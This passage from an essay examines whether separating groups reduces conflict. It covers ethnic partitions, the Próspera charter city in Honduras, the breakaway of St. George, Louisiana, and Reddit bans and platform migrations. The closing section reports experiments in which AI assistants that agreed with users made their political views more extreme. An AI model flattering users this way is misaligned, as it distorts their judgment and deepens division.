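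Nagorno-Karabakh shows that a partition can fail after decades. Armenians won control of this region of Azerbaijan in the early 1990s, and the Azerbaijanis who lived there fled. Sambanis recorded it as a partition with no renewed war or lower-level violence. The separation had removed vulnerable villages from behind enemy lines, but Azerbaijan still wanted the land back. It went to war again in 2020 with a stronger army and took the rest of the region in 2023. Nearly all of the more than 100,000 Armenians there fled.

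### Parting by agreement

None of the main tests includes Czechoslovakia, which split without a war. Sambanis explains that a war can't recur where there was none. His reasoning is sound, but it means we can learn little from these results about peaceful separations.

After the 1992 elections, the Czech leader, Václav Klaus, wanted rapid market reform, while the Slovak leader, Vladimír Mečiar, wanted slower reform and much more power for Slovakia. They agreed to dissolve Czechoslovakia without a referendum, although polls found that only a minority in either republic wanted the split. Most Czechs and Slovaks already lived in their own republics, and the border between them was well established. The governments divided most federal property two to one, roughly in line with population. Each country could then follow its own economic policy, and both joined the European Union in 2004.

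Czechoslovakia's otherwise calm division hurt some minorities, who had hardly any say in it. A new Czech citizenship law left thousands of Roma without citizenship, including many who had lived in the Czech lands for decades but whom officials now classed as Slovaks. Slovakia's Hungarians, about a tenth of its people, became a larger share of a smaller state, whose government soon restricted the official use of their language.

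Agreement to separate makes peace more likely because neither government claims the other's land, few people have to move, and nobody has a recent killing to avenge. But two governments that can negotiate a separation probably would not have fought anyway. Czechs and Slovaks might have stayed just as peaceful in one state, though with more arguments about privatization. Johnson cites research by Jaroslav Tir suggesting that peaceful partitions very rarely lead to war, but the groups in those cases may also have been unlikely to fight if they had stayed together.

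Chapman and Roeder made a wider comparison, including peaceful partitions, of countries that became independent between 1955 and 2002 and were peaceful at the start. Ethnic war or genocide later broke out in 5 of the 25 countries created by partition and 15 of the 67 others. So partition doesn't seem to produce unusually violent states. But most of the others were former colonies, so the comparison can't show what would have happened if the divided countries had stayed whole.

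South Sudan also separated by agreement, but after decades of war. Almost 99% of voters chose independence in 2011. The war between north and south did not resume in full, though the two armies fought over an oil-producing border area in 2012. In December 2013, a power struggle between South Sudan's president and his former deputy became a civil war, largely between Dinka and Nuer, which led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. A test that covered only the first two years after independence would have missed this war by five months. Shared opposition to the government in Khartoum had hidden divisions among southerners, and once they had their own state, they had its army and oil money to fight over.

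### Why the cause is hard to isolate

In every partition that kept the peace, something else also favoured peace. Turkey's army protects Northern Cyprus, and Pakistan and Bangladesh are on opposite sides of India. Peacekeepers were present after 71% of recognized partitions, but after 33% of the wars that ended in a unitary state or autonomy. Chapman and Roeder found that where peacekeepers were present, peace survived in 80% of partitions and 64% of countries that stayed whole. That gap is much smaller than in the full sample, and the 80% is based on only five cases, four of which stayed at peace.

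The strength of the winning side may also matter. Toft (2012) notes in *Self-Determination, Secession, and Civil War* that most groups that have fought to secede have failed. Those that succeeded tended to have strong armies or powerful allies, which could have kept the peace afterwards even without a new border. Recognized partitions have also come only after very deadly wars, when both sides may have been too exhausted to fight again.

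Statisticians can adjust for such differences when they have hundreds of cases, but not when they have seven. Researchers who study autonomy have used colonial history to approximate a random choice of who gets self-rule, but Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl don't believe anyone can find a comparable factor for partition.

### Moving people by force

If peace requires complete separation, then in most places some people will have to be moved against their will. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl write that "in many ways, partition just takes the problem and calls it a solution." More than ten million people fled across the new borders of India and Pakistan, and estimates of the dead range from about 200,000 to two million. Sambanis dates that civil war from 1946 to 1948, so in his data these deaths are part of the war that partition ended, not a consequence of partition. In Cyprus, well over 150,000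 Greek Cypriots fled south and tens of thousands of Turkish Cypriots moved north.

Advocates of partition propose it only as a last resort, when massacres and expulsions have already begun and no outside army will stay to stop them. They argue that people will then be driven out anyway, and that an organized transfer might save some of their lives. Whether partition saves lives overall depends on how much it lowers the risk of another war. Suppose a new war would kill 50,000 people and has a 50% chance of breaking out. Partition would save 12,500 lives on average if it cut that chance to 25%, but only 5,000 if it cut it to 40%. A transfer that killed 10,000 people would therefore save lives overall in the first case and lose them in the second. These figures leave out the harm to people who lose their homes. Researchers cannot distinguish between the two cases using the existing studies.

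The prospect of partition can also affect how people fight. Fearon (2004), in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order*, warned that if major powers support partition once violence reaches a certain level, movements that want a state have a reason to reach that level. If the new border will follow where each group lives, their armies also have a reason to drive the other group out of territory before negotiations begin. Earlier critics had raised a similar worry, and Kaufmann replied in 1998 that not many groups would start a civil war in the hope of a new state, because war is too destructive and uncertain. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl think the recognition of Croatia and Bosnia may have encouraged Kosovo's rebels, but they call the spread of such wars from one country to another more a theoretical claim than an established result.

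More recent work offers some hope that separation can be temporary. Johnson (2022), in *Partition and Peace in Civil Wars*, uses Georgia's conflict with Abkhazia and Moldova's with Transnistria to argue that partition is unlikely to end an ongoing war but can help prevent another if it separates both civilians and armed forces. He also concludes that state collapse contributes more to these wars than hatred between groups does, so displaced minorities can return peacefully once a minimally working state exists. If he is right, this weakens Kaufmann's claim that war makes living together impossible, because people most need a government that can protect them.

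## Charter cities and breakaway towns

Partition usually follows a war, but people have also tried to create new jurisdictions in peacetime. A charter city is a new city with its own laws inside an existing country, and everyone who lives there chose to move there. A breakaway town forms when residents of an area vote to leave a larger local government. Neither requires anyone to flee, but efforts to create charter cities in Honduras and a breakaway town in Louisiana still led to more than a decade of political and legal conflict.

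### Romer's idea

The economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in 2009. He thought that bad rules keep many countries poor, and survive partly because changing them requires agreement among people who disagree. In a new city on empty land, the host government could write the basic rules into a charter before anyone arrived. People who liked the rules would move there, and everyone else could stay where they were. Romer's favourite example was Hong Kong, where large numbers of people from mainland China chose to live under British administration. In Tiebout's terms, he wanted to add to the small number of towns people could choose from.

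Settlers and investors need some assurance that the host government won't change the rules once they have built homes and factories. Romer therefore wanted a foreign country with a trusted legal system, such as Canada, to guarantee the charter. Critics called this colonialism. He replied that colonial powers had used force, whereas nobody would have to live in a charter city. But people elsewhere in the host country may object to giving up control of the land, even if it is empty. Romer's early talks with the president of Madagascar failed after protesters, angry partly about a plan to lease farmland to a foreign company, helped drive the president from office.

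Later projects mostly kept the separate rules but dropped the foreign government. A private company buys the land, writes much of the rulebook and recruits residents. Investment treaties replace the foreign government as guarantor, because they let the company seek damages through international arbitration if the host country changes the rules.

### Honduras from the first zones to the repeal

In 2011, two years after a coup, the Honduran Congress created "special development regions" based on Romer's idea. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a history written from the opponents' side, reports that critics filed more than 50 constitutional challenges and that a lawyers' association accused the president and 126 members of Congress of treason. Romer left the project in September 2012, after learning that officials had made a deal with a private developer without telling the oversight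 commission he expected to chair. A month later, the Supreme Court struck the law down.

That December, Congress dismissed the four constitutional judges who had voted against the regions. Its stated reason was their ruling against a law to purge the police, but it kept the fifth judge, who had supported the regions. In 2013 it amended the constitution and passed a new law allowing "zones for employment and economic development" (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials). A lawyer challenged this law too, but the Supreme Court upheld it in May 2014. The zones' supporters cite this ruling as proof that the ZEDEs were lawful, while opponents point out that Congress had first replaced most of the constitutional judges.

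The best-known zone is Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán. Erick Brimen, a Venezuelan-born American, and his partners set up the company behind it in 2017. Its backers include venture funds associated with the investors Peter Thiel and Sam Altman. The company told the authorities that it had secured rights to buy 188 acres between the villages of Pristine Bay and Crawfish Rock and was negotiating for 350 more. This account comes from the *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), a ruling in the later dispute at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for arbitration between foreign investors and states.

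Próspera's charter provided for its own taxes, police, prosecutors and prisons, and for a default arbitration service to settle disputes inside the zone. In March 2021 the company signed a "legal stability agreement" with the zone's chief official, the technical secretary. Under the agreement, investors would keep their protections until 2064, or for ten years after any repeal of the ZEDE law if that came sooner. Honduras denies that the agreement binds it.

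Xiomara Castro, a left-wing opponent of the zones, won the presidency in November 2021. In April 2022 Congress repealed the ZEDE law. It also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but that change needed a second vote in the next session and never took effect. In December the company began arbitration against Honduras, claiming about $10.8 billion, roughly a third of the country's annual output at the time. The arbitrators may award far less, or nothing.

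### The ruling of 2024 and what followed

On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the ZEDE framework had been unconstitutional from the start. The head of the national university had filed the original challenge in July 2021, before Castro's election. Honduras had left the ICSID convention a month before the ruling, but leaving does not end pending cases.

In the arbitration, Honduras argued that the company should have tried Honduran courts first. The case continued, and the company filed its main argument in October 2025. ICSID's *Procedural Order No 7* (2026) gave outside groups until 22 July 2026 to apply for permission to submit their views.

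By then Honduras had changed course again. Nasry Asfura, a conservative, became president in January 2026 and signed the ICSID convention on 6 March. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* reports that his government wanted to restore "legal security" and attract investment in infrastructure and energy, and that Indigenous and human rights groups warned that the system puts foreign capital ahead of collective rights. Honduras ratified the convention in July, according to LatinNews' *In brief* (2026), and its membership took effect in August.

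Rejoining the convention did not make the zones legal again. In September, Cruz (2026) told investors in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* that the zones "remain legally void". Próspera ZEDE maintains that it keeps all its original powers under its investors' acquired rights, the Honduran constitution and two investment treaties. It continues to operate, although it has no legal basis according to the country's highest court.

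One part of the Honduran state has treated Próspera as a partner while another has taken legal action against people connected with it. Pineda's *Próspera* (2026), an editorial opposing the zone, reports that the economic development secretary signed an agreement with Próspera's technical secretary on 17 July, recognizing the zone as a representative to international investors. In September, after Próspera appointed its own prosecutor, the state's chief lawyer, Dagoberto Aspra, objected that the appointment did not fit Honduran law (Lopez, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*, 2026). Days later, El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reported that his office had filed a complaint against two people linked to the zone and that Próspera had proposed talks.

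In late October, Tercera Información described a renewed push to privatize whole areas of the country and said popular movements were mobilizing against it. The report comes from opponents and does not establish that the zones have regained a legal basis. A month later, Pineda still cited the 2024 ruling against the government's dealings with Próspera.

### The company, the state and the village

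The company defends Próspera on the grounds of consent, arguing that nobody has to live there and everyone who does has accepted its rules. According to Próspera, businesses in regulated industries can choose Honduran law, the law of one of about thirty other countries, or a rule tailored to them. Many disputes must be resolved within sixty days, while Honduran courts take about twenty months on average.

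The company also says that Honduras invited it to invest and then broke its word. Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants' Memorial on the Merits* (2025) claims that Honduras marketed the zones around the world and guaranteed their legal framework for 50 years. Investors would have little reason to build under rules that the next Congress could abolish.

Opponents of the zones see that guarantee as a large part of the problem. If Honduras must pay billions of dollars for repealing a law, its voters have lost much of their power to change it. Castro's government and the Supreme Court treated the zones as a threat to national sovereignty. The 2024 ruling, as Pineda summarizes it, found that the zones' autonomy affected essential parts of the country's territorial organization, justice and economy. Romer's foreign guarantor would have raised the same problem, because any promise strong enough to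 reassure settlers also limits what future voters can change.

The people of Crawfish Rock, a small English-speaking Black community, did not choose to live beside a new jurisdiction. Many feared losing their land because the ZEDE law let the state expropriate property for zones. The company has said it would not accept expropriated land, but residents would have to trust it, and any later owner, to keep that promise. In *ZEDE Próspera*, Criterio.hn describes a wall that the owners of the Pristine Bay resort built a few metres from the village, and complains that foreigners control access to beaches that are public by law. Próspera now lists clubs at Pristine Bay among its developments.

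In response to environmental complaints, Próspera says its environmental rules can be enforced by any resident or e-resident (someone who registers without living there). This does little to help villagers who reject the zone's authority and don't want to join. However, CriptoNoticias, which covers cryptocurrency, reports that opinion on Roatán is divided, and the promoters' launch announcement presented the zone as a way to make the island less dependent on tourism.

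Other communities worry that similar projects will reach them. Pineda says Próspera plans to promote investment on Garífuna land in La Ceiba, on the mainland, without consulting the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people. Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026) reports that Indigenous leaders in the La Mosquitia region made the same complaint in July 2026 about a different company's "Ciudad Blanca Tech Park".

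### How much have Próspera's residents chosen?

Próspera had 2,399 residents in March 2026 by its own count, more than twice as many as a year earlier, but only 255 lived there. Another 422 were e-residents, and 1,722 were "limited e-residents", a status Próspera offers free of charge. Most people in the count therefore joined without moving there or paying. The 255 who live there have made a more serious commitment, though some may have come for low taxes, a job or the beach.

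Residents also have less control over the rules than they would in an ordinary town. They will eventually elect five of the nine members of the zone's council, while the promoter appoints the other four. A new rule needs a two-thirds majority, or six votes, so the four appointees can block it by voting together. Residents can repeal any rule by direct vote only once there are 10,000 of them. Until then, a resident who comes to dislike a rule may find it easier to leave than to change it.

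Most people who moved to Próspera probably accept its rules, since they knew the terms and can leave, but no independent survey of them appears to exist. They have also accepted an unusual risk. Próspera itself warns that the repeal and the 2024 ruling increase the danger of political instability, violence and expropriation.

Próspera may have given a few hundred people rules that suit them better, but many of its investors and residents are foreigners who had no earlier quarrel with Hondurans over how to live. The Catholics and Protestants of Appenzell, by contrast, were already in conflict when they separated. Próspera separated few people who had been in conflict, and it created a new dispute among Hondurans.

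### St. George

Nobody had to move for St. George, Louisiana, to break away. East Baton Rouge Parish (a parish is Louisiana's equivalent of a county) shares a government with the city of Baton Rouge. In 2012 and 2013, residents of the suburbs southeast of the city tried to get their own school district but failed to win enough votes in the state legislature. They then decided to form a city, which they hoped would make it easier to get the district.

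The first petition to create the city of St. George, Louisiana, fell 71 signatures short in 2015. Organizers redrew the map, leaving out some areas where few people had signed, and tried again. In October 2019, 54% of voters inside the new boundary approved the city. The mayor of Baton Rouge and other opponents sued. Two lower courts ruled against the new city, but the state Supreme Court allowed it in April 2024.

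St. George has about 86,000 people, more than 70% of them white and fewer than 15% Black, in a parish that is nearly half Black. Supporters said they wanted better schools, less crime and local control of their taxes. They claimed that their area supplied two-thirds of the parish government's revenue and received a third of its spending. Opponents said the split would cost the rest of the parish about $48 million a year and make its schools poorer and more segregated. Supporters denied that race was a motive, but whatever their motives, the boundary left a poorer and more heavily Black population outside.

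Becoming a city did not give St. George its own schools, because creating a new school district requires an amendment to the state constitution. In 2025 the legislature agreed to put such an amendment to voters.

Only people inside the boundary could vote in 2019. If the voters were typical of all residents, the new city pleased about 46,000 people and overrode about 40,000, a net gain of roughly 7,000. But another 370,000 people live in the rest of the parish. If opponents of the split outnumbered supporters there by more than two percentage points, the gain would disappear, so the verdict can depend on who gets counted. This comparison gives losing public services the same weight as living in an unwanted city, which is debatable, and it ignores how strongly people feel.

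The result in St. George resembles Penn's simulation, in which secession tended to help the rich and hurt the poor. The dispute with Baton Rouge was about schools, money and race, so there was little moral disagreement for separation to reduce. People in both cities still live under the same state laws on abortion, guns and drugs.

### Who decides when the two sides disagree

In both cases, people outside the new jurisdiction resisted it because they feared losing tax revenue and integrated schools in Louisiana, and land, access to beaches and control over national territory in Honduras. These complaints concern where the boundary lies and what the community takes with it, so letting the community make its own rules doesn't address them.

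Baton Rouge and St. George both accepted the authority of the same court. Baton Rouge's leaders thought the new city would do serious damage, but when they lost the case, St. George became a city. Honduras and Próspera disagree about who should judge their dispute. The company relies on international arbitrators, while its opponents rely on the Honduran Supreme Court, whose 2014 and 2024 rulings contradict each other. Alexander's imagined archipelago avoids this problem because all its communities recognize one government above them. As Honduras shows, such an authority is hard to establish afterwards, when each side has already chosen the judge more likely to favour it.

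A few contested cases cannot show how often charter cities or breakaway towns succeed. Próspera and St. George are famous largely because people fought over them. Central, a suburb in the same Louisiana parish as St. George, became a city in 2005 and got its own school district two years later, but few people outside the state have heard of it. To estimate how often such separations cause lasting conflict, researchers would need a list of all proposed zones and towns, including those that opened quietly and those that never attracted residents.

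## Online communities that split, are banned or move

Online forums are jurisdictions too, since their moderators set rules, delete posts and expel members. Leaving a forum is far easier than selling a house to escape the rules of St. George, because it takes a minute and members keep the same job and family. They do lose their followers and the company of those who stay. Researchers can also read what people wrote before and after they left.

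### Reddit's bans of 2015

Reddit consists of many thousands of forums that its users create and moderate. In June 2015 the company began closing some of them under a new anti-harassment policy. One was r/fatpeoplehate, which had over 150,000 subscribers and where members posted pictures of overweight people for ridicule. Reddit also closed the smaller r/CoonTown, which was devoted to violent racism against Black Americans.

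Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, asked whether the bans reduced hate speech or just moved it around the site. They followed everyone who had posted at least five times in either forum that year, 22,211 people in the first and 3,347 in the second. They matched each person with a user who had posted about as much, had an account of similar age, and used other forums popular with the banned groups. To measure hate speech, they had a program find the 100 words most typical of each forum, then picked by hand the words used mainly to express hate, 18 for the first forum and 23 for the second.

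| After the ban | r/fatpeoplehate members | r/CoonTown members |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped posting on Reddit | 21% (matched users: 10%) | 19% (matched users: 16%) |
| Deleted their account | 12% (matched users: 11%) | 21% (matched users: 13%) |
| Excess use of hate words over matched users, hand-picked list | down 91% | down 81% |
| The same, full list of 100 words | down 82% | down 59% |

The full list includes words such as "IQ" and "welfare", which appear in both racist arguments and ordinary discussion. The smaller fall among r/CoonTown members could mean that they gave up slurs more readily than racist arguments, or that they kept discussing ordinary subjects.

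The counts before the ban include posts in the banned forums, so hate words would have become rarer even if nobody's behaviour elsewhere had changed. A stricter test is whether members went on to use those words in other forums. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,201 forums where former r/fatpeoplehate members at least doubled their activity, and 275 where former r/CoonTown members did. Neither the newcomers nor the existing users of those forums used significantly more hate words after the ban. Local moderators and customs may have restrained the newcomers, in which case the change of rules altered their behaviour but not necessarily their views.

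Some of those who left Reddit regrouped on Voat, a rival site, where Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames identical to those of r/fatpeoplehate members. The researchers concluded that Reddit had made these people "someone else's problem" and probably had not made the internet as a whole less hateful. In BBC News' *Reddit troll ban helped cut hateful speech*, the media scholar Whitney Phillips warned that studies of a single platform can create "a sense of false security".

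### Forums that moved together

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two communities that moved from Reddit to new websites. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Reddit hid it from searches in 2019 and stopped most members from posting in February 2020, but by then its moderators had built and advertised their own website. The other was r/Incels, a forum for "involuntary celibates", men who believe that their looks doom them to rejection by women. Reddit banned it in November 2017, and its members quickly organized a move. The researchers compared more than six million posts from the 120 days before and after each move.

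When the communities moved, the number of people posting each day fell from about 7,600 to 2,800 in the Trump community and from about 960 to 180 in the incel one. Fewer newcomers joined, probably because people browsing Reddit no longer came across the forums. Posts per member rose because the most committed members were the ones who moved. Members whom the researchers could trace by username typically posted about 43% less than before in the Trump community and 31% less in the incel one.

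Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured hostility with Google software that scores each post from 0 to 1 for severe toxicity, and counted posts above 0.8 as toxic. Among the Trump supporters they could trace, the share of toxic posts rose by about 32%. These users also wrote "we" 20% more often and "they" 8% more often. Toxicity rose by about 10% among the incels, but this could be due to chance. The researchers could trace only 286 incels, too few to detect a modest change reliably.

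After a community moves, it can produce fewer hostile posts in total even as a larger share of its posts becomes hostile. The Trump community wrote 55% fewer posts after its move, but among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as Democrats and communists, the toxic share rose by 42%. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 posts about these targets had been toxic, and that the community had written 1,000 of them a day. If they fell as much as other posts, there would now be 450 a day, about 13 of them toxic. Outsiders would have fewer toxic posts to worry about, but a larger share of what members read about these targets would be toxic. The researchers leave open which matters more, since nobody knows how closely either number tracks harassment or violence offline.

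The researchers attribute the rise in toxicity to the loss of Reddit's moderation. If they are right, members may have started writing what they already thought. Group polarization could also have made their views more extreme once they were talking only to each other. The posts don't show which explanation is correct.

### What measures of toxic language miss

Toxicity scores and word lists measure how people write, which is only loosely related to what they think of their opponents. A courteous post arguing that some citizens should lose the vote may get a low toxicity score. The Google software also overstates the toxicity of posts that mention marginalized groups and posts in African American English. This bias matters less when a study compares the same community before and after a move than when it compares two communities that discuss different subjects or use different dialects.

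Word lists also go out of date as groups invent new terms. Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2021), in *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, tracked the distinctive vocabulary of banned forums, not just hate words, to see whether members kept using it after a ban. They describe earlier evidence on how well bans work as mixed.

Researchers who collect public posts also can't see private messages or the feelings of people who read without writing. If a user stops arguing because she has decided the other side can't be persuaded, the forum will look calmer.

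### New users or changed minds

Reddit as a whole became more politically divided around the 2016 American election. Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, studied 5.1 billion comments in about 10,000 forums from 2005 to 2018. They placed each forum on a left–right scale according to where else its users commented, so a forum that shared many users with r/Conservative, for instance, scored further right. The share of political comments that appeared in far-left or far-right forums rose from 2.8% in January 2015 to 24.8% in November 2016.

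Before 2016, only 2% to 3% of active users shifted towards either extreme by at least one standard deviation over twelve months. The share peaked at 11.3% in November 2016. People who first commented on politics in 2016 wrote 38% of the political comments, and the increase in polarization was 2.17 times what it would have been if these newcomers had been no more polarized than users in 2015. By that calculation, newcomers account for about 54% of the increase and existing users for the other 46%.

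The whole increase came from the right, where comments moved into more extreme forums, while the left and centre hardly changed. Waller and Anderson link the shift to the election and to the growth of forums such as r/The_Donald. Time spent on Reddit made no difference, which counts against the idea that the site gradually makes its users more extreme. But the scale measures where people comment, so a Democrat who went to r/The_Donald to argue would count as moving right.

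Polarization could also rise if moderates gave up and left. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about Britain's departure from the European Union, found no sign of this. Departing users looked slightly more polarized than those who stayed, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for how active and well connected users were. About half of the people who had exchanged comments with a very active user returned in the next period, compared with a third of those who had not. People seem to stay where others talk with them, much as they stay in a town for family and work.

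### Leaving Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. Some users left because they disliked his approach to moderation. Many tried Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, and later Bluesky, which looks and works much like the old Twitter. Bluesky had three million users when it opened to everyone in February 2024 and 25.9 million that December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026). *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) lists Brazil's temporary ban on X and the American election of November 2024 among the likely reasons for its growth.

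*Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) tracked about 207,000 academics on Twitter and found that those who posted about certain political and social topics were more likely to move to Bluesky. The strongest predictors were posts about Twitter itself, affirmative action and artificial intelligence. Research on the earlier move to Mastodon found that existing social ties also influenced migration.

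*How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026) found that only about 20% of X users who were anxious about their privacy and announced they were leaving stopped posting there altogether. The rest cut back for a while or soon resumed. Unlike people who move house, people who join a new platform can keep using the old one, because a second account is free.

Many Democrats stayed on X but mostly stopped posting. In Hirschman's terms, they gave up voice without fully choosing exit. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, compared two large surveys of American citizens. In 2020, Democratic voters' share of posts on Twitter was about 45 percentage points larger than Republican voters' share. By 2024, Republicans had a small lead, a swing of about 50 points. Democrats still visited the platform, however, and still made up slightly more of its users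 than Republicans did.

In the survey, the audiences of the largest platforms became more politically balanced between 2020 and 2024, mainly because their Democratic lean shrank. Smaller platforms, which are grouped together in the survey, went from leaning strongly Republican to leaning Democratic. These shifts do not show Americans dividing neatly into Democratic and Republican platforms. Törnberg suggests that Republicans were returning from sites such as Trump's Truth Social while Democrats were leaving for Bluesky, Mastodon and Threads. But he compares overall figures for each year rather than following individuals, so he can't show who moved where. The second survey also ended too soon to capture most of what followed the 2024 election.

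### Servers that cut each other off

Mastodon resembles Kukathas's archipelago more closely than any other large network does. Each server has its own owner and rules, and no central authority governs them all. People on different servers can normally follow and reply to each other. But an administrator can block another server (defederation). Users of the two servers then cannot reach each other, and they lose their follows between the servers, even if they had no part in the dispute.

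In 2019 Gab, a social network popular with the far right, switched to Mastodon's software, which allowed it to connect to other Mastodon servers. Mastodon's developers could not forbid the switch because anyone may use the software. Many server administrators blocked Gab instead, and it later disconnected from other servers. Its members kept their own rules, and most other Mastodon users never had to see their posts.

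A server can block every message from another server, so it can prevent spillovers more completely than any town could. But blocking can't satisfy administrators with external preferences, who object to what people on other servers read. When Meta, the owner of Facebook, began connecting Threads to the network in late 2023, hundreds of administrators promised to block it, and some also threatened a boycott, saying they would block servers that did not.

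A member who dislikes such a decision can move to another server and take her followers along, though not her old posts. Her new server may also have blocked some of her friends. Bluesky leaves more of the blocking to individuals, who can block accounts one by one or use lists compiled by others. *MurkySky* (2025) notes that Bluesky is decentralized in its underlying technology but gives users a single network. A Bluesky user can therefore avoid someone without cutting off everyone else on a server.

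### Calmer talk after a split

*A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found that Bluesky had relatively little toxic language and mostly left-leaning users, and that only 0.5% of accounts were moderated. On X, *F*** You Biden* (2026) found that replies across party lines during an election were significantly more toxic than replies within a party. The side that posted more hostile content did not receive the most hostile replies. Neither study followed the same people through a move, so they can't show whether separation changed how anyone behaved.

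Separation can make online discussion more civil without changing anyone's attitude. Suppose 5% of replies to opponents are toxic, compared with 1% of replies to allies. On a mixed platform where 40% of replies go to opponents, 2.6% of all replies are toxic. If people split up and only 5% of replies go to opponents, the figure falls to 1.2%, even though everyone treats allies and opponents as before. The drop benefits people who used to receive the abuse, but it doesn't show that either side dislikes the other less.

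The people who still post may give a worse impression of each side. In Törnberg's surveys, people whose feelings toward the two parties differed most posted about politics most often. On X, this link grew stronger between 2020 and 2024, even as people posted less overall. A Democrat who visits X to see what Republicans think may therefore read mostly posts by the angriest Republicans.

### How wider contact could create two camps

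Petter Törnberg, who made that survey comparison, had earlier proposed a computer model in which people divide into two hostile camps because they meet too many people from outside their own locality (*How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting*, 2022). Most fears about online sorting assume nearly the opposite, that people grow hostile because they never hear from the other side.

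An invented country with two parties, Red and Blue, shows how this could happen. It has two towns, each half Red and half Blue. Nearly everyone in the first town hunts, and hardly anyone in the second does. Knowing someone's party therefore doesn't help predict whether they hunt, and Reds and Blues in the first town can hunt together. Then people go online, meet members of their own party from the other town and start to copy them. Each conversation makes two people more alike, but the result may be that Reds in both towns hunt and Blues don't. If the same thing happens to churches, cars and football teams, people from opposing parties have little left in common.

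The University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022) gives the example of a Mississippi Republican who may have more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Texas Republican. As long as that is so, opponents on one question are allies on another, which limits how much they dislike each other. On this view, some separation between places protects variety.

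However, the model supports separation only when people sort into many localities that differ from each other but each include members of both parties. People who leave X for Bluesky with members of their own party are doing something closer to the opposite, because they replace a politically mixed place with a national group of allies. Small forums about gardening or a home town fit the model better.

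The German conversations, which reduced hostility, need not contradict it, because those opponents met privately and in person and had two hours to find something in common. Törnberg told Hendrix (2022), in *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, that online contact between parties resembles a conflict more than an exchange of arguments. He accepts that some forums, such as the neo-Nazi site Stormfront, are echo chambers. He also thinks American politics in the 1950s and 1960s was less polarized partly because it shut out questions about some people's basic rights, so less polarization is not always an improvement.

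### Clusters without a ranking algorithm

Another common explanation is the algorithms that choose what users see. Larooij and Törnberg tested this in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) with 500 simulated users, each based on a real respondent to an American election survey. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, determined what each user posted and shared and whom they followed. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular posts from other accounts.

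The simulated users soon clustered by party. The researchers measured this with an index,

(*E* − *I*) / (*E* + *I*),

where *E* is the number of follows across party lines and *I* the number within a party. Over five runs it averaged −0.84, which means that only about 8% of follows crossed party lines. An index of 0 would mean that half did.

This basic version still used an algorithm that favoured popular posts. A version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order is the better test. It spread attention much more evenly, with the most-followed user having 56 followers instead of 203, but users clustered by party as much as before. Showing people more posts from opponents also made little difference. Favouring posts that software rated as empathetic and well reasoned helped most, but it raised the share of follows across party lines to only about 13%.

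Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the clusters come from the way people share posts and find new accounts to follow. As in Schelling's model, nobody has to plan the separation. But language models learn from text about how partisans behave, so the simulated users' behavior may reflect a stereotype. Two other language models gave similar results, but they may have learned the same stereotype. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports that a different simulation, with 13,835 such users, gave results similar to an experiment's on people. That experiment tested how much people engage with news when a platform shows them more of it, not whom they choose to follow.

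### Forced and voluntary departures

Platform owners ban people they find intolerable, while people who leave voluntarily do so because they can't tolerate the platform. The evidence on bans comes from racists, Trump supporters and incels, and much of the evidence on voluntary departures comes from academics and Democrats. If toxicity rose in one group but not the other, the reason could be who they were rather than how they left.

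Members' ability to regroup seems to matter in both cases. Reddit closed the copies of r/fatpeoplehate that sprang up after the ban before they could grow. Members of the Trump forum had months to prepare, and thousands of them moved. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore advise platforms that intend to ban a community to do it early, while there are fewer people to move. To follow that advice, a platform has to recognize a dangerous community early, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues point out that somebody has to decide what counts as deviant.

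Bans and voluntary departures can have opposite effects on the people who stay. The Reddit forums that took in banned members did not become more hateful, and their users no longer shared a site with r/CoonTown. When Democrats stop posting on X, its remaining users lose the people most likely to answer a false claim about Democrats. This is the loss of critics that Hirschman described, and it can happen even if the critics keep their accounts.

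When members of a banned forum build their own site, they also get rules they prefer, so the rules on both sites fit their members better. But counting the members who are content with their forum's rules leaves out the people the forum targets. Black Americans were never members of r/CoonTown, and they gain little if the same people make the same threats on Voat.

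## What personalized AI does to disagreement

Personalized AI adapts its behaviour to one user's views, tastes or instructions. It can separate people further than moving to a new community does. Members of a forum that moves to its own website still have to put up with each other, but two neighbours who ask an AI assistant the same question about abortion may get different answers, each based on the information it has about them. In experiments, assistants that agreed with people made their political opinions slightly more extreme and left them less willing to settle quarrels, but most of this evidence comes from one conversation per participant.

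### How an assistant comes to fit its user

Most assistants use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce replies. A company usually serves the same model to millions of users and can adapt it to each person in several ways.

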